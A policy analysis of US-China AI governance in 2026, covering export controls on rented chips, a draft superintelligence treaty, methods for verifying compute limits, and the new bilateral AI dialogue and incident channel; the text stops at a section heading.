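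The largest new restriction came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It extended the rules on chip sales to Chinese companies to cover chips that those companies rent, wherever the data centre is. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in American export rules.

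This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the equivalent as about 330 chips of a newer type. The figures are compatible because the newer chips are faster.

At half their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a modest language model. They would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶, the scale at which some regulators start treating a model as frontier AI. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for smaller projects but makes it much harder for them to train the largest models abroad.

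The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. American officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban.

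If the estimate of a tenfold American lead in compute counts rented chips as Chinese, losing all of them would widen the lead to about thirteenfold. The actual effect will probably be smaller, since some customers will get licences and others will stay below the threshold.

Beijing replied the next day. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. By "long-arm jurisdiction" he meant Washington's regulation of business between China and third countries.

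Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the same newspaper that the rule was hasty and reflected domestic pressure and power struggles between American departments. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Joe Biden's White House, also linked its timing to domestic events. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting, although it had suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024. Trump and Xi met in a friendly atmosphere on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect, and left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so Beijing may have been delaying its response. Its behaviour in Shenzhen still suggests that chip controls do not prevent it from talking, but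 it is less clear whether it would accept limits on its AI while the controls remain.

### Chips as a price

The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese restraint on frontier AI. Belfield (2024), at the University of Cambridge, developed one version of this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. He modelled this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined partly to gain full nuclear cooperation with the United States.

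Suppose, for illustration, that the controls hold China to 80 per cent of the American pace. After a year without an agreement, its lag grows from 7 months to 9.4. If Washington instead lifts the controls and both countries slow to half speed, the lag stays at 7 months, and the world has six more months to prepare for what the leading models would otherwise have been able to do by the end of that year. The United States gives up 2.4 months of extra lead, while China loses some of its own progress but stops falling further behind.

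The strongest argument for the trade is that it would answer the Chinese charge that limits are meant to keep China down. Chips would also give Beijing a continuing reason to comply, because Washington could stop later deliveries if it found a violation. An agreement on training would need a record of where the chips are, and legally sold chips might be easier to track than smuggled ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia chips that are barred from export to China. If he is right, some chips are already going untracked under the current controls.

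Opponents reply that nobody can take back a chip after delivery. If China accepted the chips and then developed AI at full speed while the United States kept to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. The chips would also have military uses.

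Part of this case rests on a forecast that the next few years will decide the competition. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions that assumption and notes that Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If the competition lasts decades, a temporary advantage in chips matters less, and giving some of it up does less damage. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any trade, cite estimates that the American hold on the supply chain will halve in five to ten years. If those estimates are right, Washington has more to offer in a trade now than it will later.

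Washington could reduce the risk by renting out computing power instead of selling chips. It could cut off access to a rented data centre within hours, whereas chips sold to China would keep working for years. The November rule restricts such rentals, but officials could use its case-by-case licences to reopen them gradually in return for specific commitments. Beijing might dislike this arrangement because Chinese companies would depend on computing power that the United States could cut off, a dependence that already worries Chinese writers.

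Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, and Maria Cantwell, a leading Democratic senator, has criticised the administration for doing too little to keep chips from China. A president who relaxed the controls would face opposition from both parties. A deal would also be difficult for Beijing, which calls the controls illegitimate. If it accepted limits on its AI to get the controls removed, it would be conceding that Washington had the right to impose them.

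### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. It is meant to prevent "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to make it safe. They think working out how may take decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

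The small number of chips makes sense given how long they would take to reach the two limits. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but need almost four years to reach the upper one. A cheater could still hide small runs, but would have to combine many secret clusters to hide a large run.

These limits are far below what developers use now. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would make it illegal to train either model again, although people could keep using existing models. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the scale at which the Chinese standards framework places advanced systems in a separate tier.

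The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful countries could join the council later. Both founders could check compliance through their own intelligence agencies as well as the treaty's shared system. Scher and colleagues justify this special role by pointing to the two countries' dominance of the field. They expect a pause by only these two to fail within a couple of years, once the next closest developer caught up.

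Some of this should appeal to Beijing, which would have the same formal status as Washington. The draft's designers also admit that their plan gives up the American technological lead, by which they mean that the lead would stop growing and matter less. China would still not catch up, because the draft's ceiling is below the models that both countries already have. This is the case in the table where both sides stop and the gap stays at 7 months.

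A halt to training would also keep China behind in using AI, perhaps for decades. The draft permits people to run existing models, and a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies.

Beijing would probably object even more to the limits on research. The draft would prohibit work on better training methods, which would close the main loophole in any limit measured in operations. But Chinese companies have fewer chips than American ones and depend more on such methods, so the ban would set them back more.

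The draft also keeps export controls on chips and manufacturing equipment among its enforcement tools, along with sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. A Chinese negotiator would ask whether the controls would still apply to China after it joined. If they did, China would be accepting limits on its AI development while remaining under export controls, the combination that Global Times condemned in Amodei's plan. If they did not, China would be getting access to chips in exchange for restraint, a trade that Congress opposes.

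A limit closer to the level of the best American models would suit China better, because China could catch up before it had to stop. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and methods keep improving, but they allow for negotiators to change it. Washington would then have to decide whether avoiding a dangerous system was worth letting China catch up.

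## Verification: what China has accepted and what AI agreements would need

The draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, including those in China's military institutes and American AI companies. Each government would want to see enough of the other's computing to be sure the other was complying, while revealing as little as possible of its own. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

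### A minimum and a maximum

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, describe two requirements for monitoring. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make secret cheating not worth the risk. The security requirement is that it must not reveal so much else that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

A simplified version of their model shows where the minimum comes from. Let q be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and p the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat gains from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit of the agreement that the cheat stands to lose. With no discount for future benefits, a state will comply if

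[q + (1 − q)p]S ≥ qG − k

The cheat loses S if monitoring exposes the effort or if the effort succeeds, because success makes the new weapon visible. Suppose G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. If q is 0.2, monitoring must expose at least 38 per cent of unfinished efforts to deter cheating. If cheats can work faster and q rises to 0.3, the minimum is 71 per cent.

The maximum depends on what else the monitoring reveals. Suppose access that could expose more than 60 per cent of efforts would also show the monitoring state how to win a conflict.

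| Case | Minimum | Maximum | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating is slow | 38% | 60% | Yes, with monitoring between 38% and 60% |
| Cheating is fast | 71% | 60% | No |
| Cheating is fast, but inspectors use methods that hide unrelated secrets | 71% | 80% | Yes, with monitoring between 71% and 80% |

When states can cheat quickly and inspections cannot avoid exposing unrelated secrets, no level of monitoring works, even though both states would benefit from an agreement and neither is acting in bad faith.

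Some agreements need no inspectors because satellites and spies already provide the minimum monitoring required. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War limits were like this. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage. They could not agree to limit armies, because France insisted on inspections and Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

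Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. The US government concluded that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be weak evidence that China was cheating.

Politicians decide how much certainty verification must provide. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven, and that no seismologist had calculated either number. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects similar arguments over AI, in which opponents of an agreement present every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

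The conflict is more severe for some technologies than for others. According to *Dual Use Deception*, states need more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the monitoring is more intrusive when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. Daley places AI between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen. A big data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but its chips may serve a shopping website one day and an intelligence agency the next.

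Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be riskier for closed states because they have more to hide, which would make it riskier for China than for the United States. But American companies have better models, so a Chinese inspector in San Francisco might see more worth copying than an American inspector in Hangzhou would.

### Chemical inspectors in Chinese factories

China has a long record of admitting foreign inspectors to private industry. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Under the convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit civilian factories whose products could be used to make chemical weapons. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian factories, which China's State Council Information Office says is more than any other member. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador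 Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, put the number of factory inspections at more than 540 and said that none had left an issue unresolved. Shen gave these figures to the OPCW's executive council, which could easily have corrected them.

The total is high partly because China has the world's largest chemical industry. But China also did more than the minimum to keep inspections going during the pandemic, when its borders were nearly closed. Its position paper on industry verification (China, 2023) mentions five temporary points of entry for inspectors and some inspections over two consecutive weeks. The paper also describes a Chinese catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals, cross-checked with the OPCW's staff, that helps companies declare what they make.

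In the same paper, China asks for inspectors to have less discretion in judging what they find, and for member governments to approve any temporary measures introduced by OPCW staff. It also wants inspections to be spread more evenly among countries. The selection method favours plants that inspectors have never visited, and the number of countries with such plants is due to fall from 50 to 30 within several years. China proposes that a plant should count as unvisited again after a certain time, which would send inspectors back to the other countries. These changes would reduce the burden on China, but as the most inspected country it has a fair reason to ask for them.

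Beijing is much warier of inspections that start from an accusation. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used this right. China's *Position Paper* (2008) treats challenge inspection as a tool for exceptional circumstances and calls on members to prevent or penalise its abuse.

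Shen also objects to the OPCW teams that identify who has used chemical weapons, saying the convention gives them no such power. Beijing would probably raise the same objection if an AI agreement let an international body decide whose system had caused an incident.

### The Yinhe and the laboratory exchanges

A mistaken American accusation may help to explain China's concern about abuse. In the summer of 1993, American officials claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the ship waited at sea for weeks. Saudi and Chinese officials then searched its cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but the US government did not apologise.

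Chinese diplomats concluded that a powerful country can make such a charge on secret intelligence and face no consequences if it is wrong. But the search also cleared China in front of American witnesses, which Beijing's denials had failed to do. A country that expects false accusations has some reason to want a trusted way to disprove them.

Li Bin tells a similar story about nuclear scientists in his essay for Brookings. After China had shown American scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site, the United States went back on its offer to receive Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site. The two countries' laboratories nevertheless began an official exchange programme in the mid-1990s. The programme ended after the 1999 Cox Report, in which a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

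Scientists tried to revive the programme under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Li says the attempts failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial". Li writes from the Chinese side of the dispute, and an American official who believed the espionage charge could hardly have signed such a statement. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Congress had decided the exchanges were above the maximum. Li says Chinese organisers have worried ever since that Washington will again block its half of a bargain.

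### Verification for others, or for later

China's nuclear facilities have been inspected much less than its chemical plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. As a nuclear-weapon state, China does not have to accept these safeguards, but it has volunteered some civilian facilities. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information. China's protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it is no check on the Chinese arsenal. The United States also excludes its military sites from its arrangements with the IAEA.

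China has argued that a treaty on space weapons can be agreed before a system for verifying it. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a ban on placing weapons in outer space, and they revised the draft in 2014. It contained no verification system, which they were willing to leave for a later protocol. The United States objected to this, and also because the draft did not cover weapons fired at satellites from the ground, such as the one China tested in 2007.

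Beijing's reasoning has some merit, since inspecting every satellite before launch would expose a lot of technology. But the reasoning is hard to reconcile with China's objection that nobody could verify a fissile material moratorium.

In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government asks for "verifiable" cuts from the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals and for a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Shen wants closer monitoring of Japan's work to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. Countries other than China would bear most of the burden of the nuclear and chemical proposals, but not of the biological one.

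The United States has also been selective about verification. It insisted on detailed verification of nuclear treaties but rejected a draft protocol on biological weapons in 2001. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the subjects that divided the negotiators. American AI companies would also worry about commercial confidentiality.

Beijing has repeatedly demanded a return visit for each inspection, the same rules for everyone, written limits on where inspectors may go and what they may decide, and protection against spying and false charges. Reciprocity may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. If American experts examined computing records at DeepSeek, Chinese experts would expect to do the same at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic already accuses Chinese laboratories of copying its models.

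The chemical precedent also has limits. Inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance on the spot, but no simple measurement shows what a chip has been computing. Data centre inspections might have to be far more frequent, too. China received 75 factory inspections from 2018 to 2022, or about 15 a year, though the pandemic reduced the number. Monthly visits to just 20 data centres would mean 240 a year.

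### What each method can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing is what it claims to be, and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. The study, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

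| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to test | Where chips are, how many there are, and perhaps plans for training | Ready now |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large data centres, and whether they are running | Images add little to what intelligence agencies know; power readings show when a site is busy or has failed | Ready now, but only as a supplement |
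| Chip counts | Chips that have left a declared site | The size of a country's computing capacity, and who supplied it | Counting by hand is ready; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Checks on computing work | Forbidden training at a known site | Models, code and data, unless the method shields them | Mostly needs years of research |
| On-site inspection | False statements about equipment and its use | Layout, equipment, staff and security | Ready if governments allow it |
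| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Potentially anything that the person knows | Ready, but reliability is uncertain |

A declaration is useful because a later discovery can contradict it. If a government lists ten large data centres and a satellite shows an eleventh, the government has to explain the omission. But the list could also help an attacker, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out about declared military bases. China would be reluctant to publish such a list, though it might give one to Washington in confidence.

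Power readings set a rough limit on how many chips a site can run. If an H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of them. The readings do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to distinguish the two using power readings alone when the other party is a determined state.

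Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the most advanced chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would count the chips at each data centre and leave cameras to check that they stay there. The two governments could start this immediately, without new technology, if they were willing to let inspectors in.

If Chinese companies hold Nvidia chips that American rules bar from export, the serial numbers recorded in a chip count would be evidence against whoever supplied the chips. Beijing would therefore be very unlikely to agree to a count unless Washington promised not to use the results to enforce its export controls. Congress would probably see such a promise as an amnesty for smugglers.

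Inspectors need more than a count of chips to know how a data centre is using them. The centre could keep a register of its work and show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden training run. For example, a centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm work that used 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations at half the chips' maximum speed, which is about half of the 10²⁴ at which the MIRI draft bans training. Two such months together would exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over time.

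To test the register, inspectors could repeat a random sample of the listed work and compare the results. If 100 entries were false, repeating 3 per cent of the register would expose at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, assuming that a repeat always revealed a false entry. The inspectors would need the code and data for the sampled work, so they would have to repeat it in a data centre that both countries trusted to keep secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

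Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device outside the chips that would help with these checks. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, so that a computer could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would measure physical signs, such as power use, to estimate how much computing the chips had done. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. The taps in particular would handle valuable secrets, so neither country would allow them until it was confident that the raw data could not leave the building.

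Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones to anything outside it. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which needs little traffic between groups, but the groups would be poorly suited to training a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment but not any code. This probably reveals less than any other method of checking what chips do.

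Countries may also want to confirm the results of each other's safety tests. Some Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which seals off code and data while the chip processes them. In principle, an American test could run on a Chinese model without the Americans seeing the model or the Chinese seeing the questions. This is a software version of the information barriers that nuclear inspectors use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. The science of testing models is also immature.

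The timing of inspections matters as much as their thoroughness. Daley points out that a system which detects a forbidden model only after its developer has trained and copied it provides "information, not a warning". If inspectors come once every 180 days, a visit has only a 50 per cent chance of falling during a 90-day training run. Monthly visits or permanent sensors would catch the run in progress. Sensors might suit China better because fewer foreigners would have to enter its data centres.

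### People as a source of evidence

Interviews and whistleblowers require no new hardware. China has accepted the principle of interviews for its chemical industry by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's government could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. That would reassure Beijing, but a Chinese researcher would be unlikely to report a secret state project in front of a Chinese official.

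Whistleblower schemes would be even more sensitive. Scher mentions asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which have totalled more than $2 billion since 2010. To the Ministry of State Security, offering money and an American visa for secrets would look much like recruiting a spy. Whistleblowing would also give Beijing better information about American companies than Washington would get about Chinese ones, because American employees could talk to journalists and sue their employers, which Chinese employees mostly could not do.

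People would matter most to verification if an agreement limited research as well as training. Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, so he turns to the researchers. He thinks tens of thousands of them might be relevant, and he lists 28 possible measures. One would station auditors permanently in AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

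Few of these measures look acceptable to both governments. Full-time foreign auditors at Huawei or DeepSeek would be far more intrusive than anything China has accepted under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Chinese auditors at OpenAI would face fierce opposition in Congress. A limit on large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on research.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

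Inspectors could find out roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back:

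distance ≤ (300 km per ms × 10 ms) / 2 = 1,500 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is probably closer, because signals in optical cable travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be nearby on a congested network.

Such a check could be useful in Southeast Asia, where Washington worries about smuggling. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds would show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had not gone to Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

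The check also reveals little about a chip's exact location. A circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometres covers about seven million square kilometres, nearly three-quarters of the area of China, so nobody could use it to aim a missile. More servers and stricter time limits would narrow the area, so negotiators could choose a precision that meets the agreement's needs and that the host country can tolerate. The check still depends on protecting the secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think that current chips probably need better security to do this.

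### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to a similar American idea shows that a verification method would not be acceptable to China just because it was technically modest. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they could be exported. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions, as well as claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and said it opposed kill switches.

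The regulator published no technical evidence with its accusation, so the episode is better evidence of Beijing's suspicions than of what the H20 can do. The accusation also conflated location checks with remote shutdown. A location check shows where a chip is, while a remote shutdown would let a foreign government stop a Chinese data centre in a crisis. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip with location checks has no remote shutdown, and has more reason to suspect one when the American politicians who want tracking also want to hold back Chinese AI.

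China had a commercial motive too. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. The security concern could still be real. The United States has kept Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks because it fears Chinese spying, and it would not let Huawei build the monitors for American data centres.

For an AI agreement, the main difficulty is that Cotton's proposal would have been an American rule, enforced through an American company to deny chips to China. The same timing check would look different to Beijing if it also located American chips and sent its results to both governments. Beijing has not had to respond to such an offer, so the H20 dispute does not show that it would reject every location check.

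### What both sides could build or check

The verification method China would trust least is probably a security feature inside an American-designed chip. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most complete view of what chips do, but they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. Even if China could read the design, it would have to confirm that the factory had followed it, and checking a finished chip this way is still an open research problem. Washington will have the same difficulty with Huawei's chips as Chinese companies move to them.

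Devices outside the chip are more promising. Power meters are the simplest, since each country could attach its own meter to the same cable and compare the readings. Location servers are also easy to share, because each government could run its own and time the chip's replies, although the key that signs those replies would still be inside the chip.

Network taps are more complicated, but both countries' engineers could design them together and then test units at random. If one side secretly altered 10 out of 100 taps, the other would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by dismantling 20 at random, as long as its engineers could recognise the alteration. The taps would have to be simple enough for that, which is another reason to prefer them to a modern AI chip with billions of transistors.

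A shared data centre for repeating declared computing work would need guards, equipment and software that both countries accepted. It could be small, because inspectors would repeat only a sample of the work. A third country such as Singapore might host it, though China and the United States would each want their own staff there at all times. The data centre is probably the hardest part of the system to build.

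The two governments cannot do intelligence work jointly, but they could agree not to obstruct some of each other's. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used for verification. A similar clause on AI could protect satellite observation of data centres. Neither government would extend the clause to hacking, which both already complain about.

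Daley wants any monitoring system to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. A future AI system could combine records that look harmless today with satellite images, hiring data and supply records to work out a laboratory's schedule. Better analysis can therefore make agreement harder, because it makes the data more useful to spies as well as making cheating easier to detect. Strict limits on how long inspectors may keep records would reduce this risk but would also make old violations harder to investigate.

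All of this can start before there is a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, many of which later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. China joined the work ten years before it signed the ban. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing, which could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

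A first exercise could use a few hundred chips in each country and a model with public weights, such as one of DeepSeek's or OpenAI's gpt-oss. One team would run declared work on the chips, and the other would try to confirm it from power readings, network records and repeated samples. Both would then report what else they had learned about the site. The results would give negotiators a first measurement of how far apart the minimum and the maximum are for AI.

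## The US–China AI dialogue and the incident channel

China and the United States have agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong with it. Each promise takes up about a sentence in the texts they have published. They have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres, even on a trial basis.

### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks about AI at their San Francisco summit in November 2023. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to an October 2026 edition of China Central Television's programme *World Weekly*. The programme mentions the Lima statement on nuclear weapons of November 2024 but does not mention a second round of AI talks under Biden.

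Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold government talks. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the programme that the two leaders had also agreed in principle on a channel for incidents. On 7 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks were coming within weeks. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to Xinhua.

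The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

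Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva, but outside that mechanism.

China's foreign ministry has a coordinator for AI, who also runs its arms control department, but the vice premier who negotiates tariffs now leads the AI talks with Washington. He and Bessent meet often and report to the two presidents, so they can get decisions that arms control specialists could not. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the talks on AI accidents. Bessent is asking Beijing to cooperate on AI while his department restricts China's access to computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council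 directed and wrote the November rule that limits Chinese access to rented chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### What the two texts say

Trump and Xi endorsed the results at their Washington summit. The White House released the American text late on Friday 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares it with the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, as given in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

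| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| What happened | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
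| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The texts are so similar that officials probably agreed on one version and then changed the term for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to stop using "artificial intelligence". CBS News reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text still uses "AI", as did Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen two months later, so Beijing has at most tolerated the American term.

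The difference would matter only if someone took "SI" literally. An American official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could then say that a chatbot that breaks into a website isn't a superintelligence. This would be a poor excuse, because Trump's order makes SI the American name for the whole technology.

The lack of a definition of "incident" is more serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. A stolen model would be the most awkward case, because American companies would often suspect a Chinese thief.

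The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the exchanges and called for a global system centred on the United Nations. China Economic Net published a commentary expressing hope that the dialogue will help the two countries build global rules, and complaining that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation. A narrow arrangement for warnings would be compatible with both governments' positions.

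### November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but AFP carried the same words. Sharing these practices would go further than an emergency channel and is close to what Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has asked for.

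When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also promised greater cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for the relationship, and that Washington had not yet published its own account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day is not in any written statement.

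Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Back in Washington, he said the United States and China could establish safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

The November round of talks was apparently separate from the summit. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI round for 27 November and were still settling the agenda and the participants. It is not yet clear whether the meeting went ahead, who attended or what followed. Neither government published much about the first round, so a lack of news would not prove that this one failed.

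It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Rudd said in the October programme that, as far as he knew, it was running. About five weeks later, Bessent said the two countries were setting it up, and on 19 November Veja reported that they had not settled the details. These accounts could all be right if officials know whom to call but have not agreed on when to call.

### How a warning would travel

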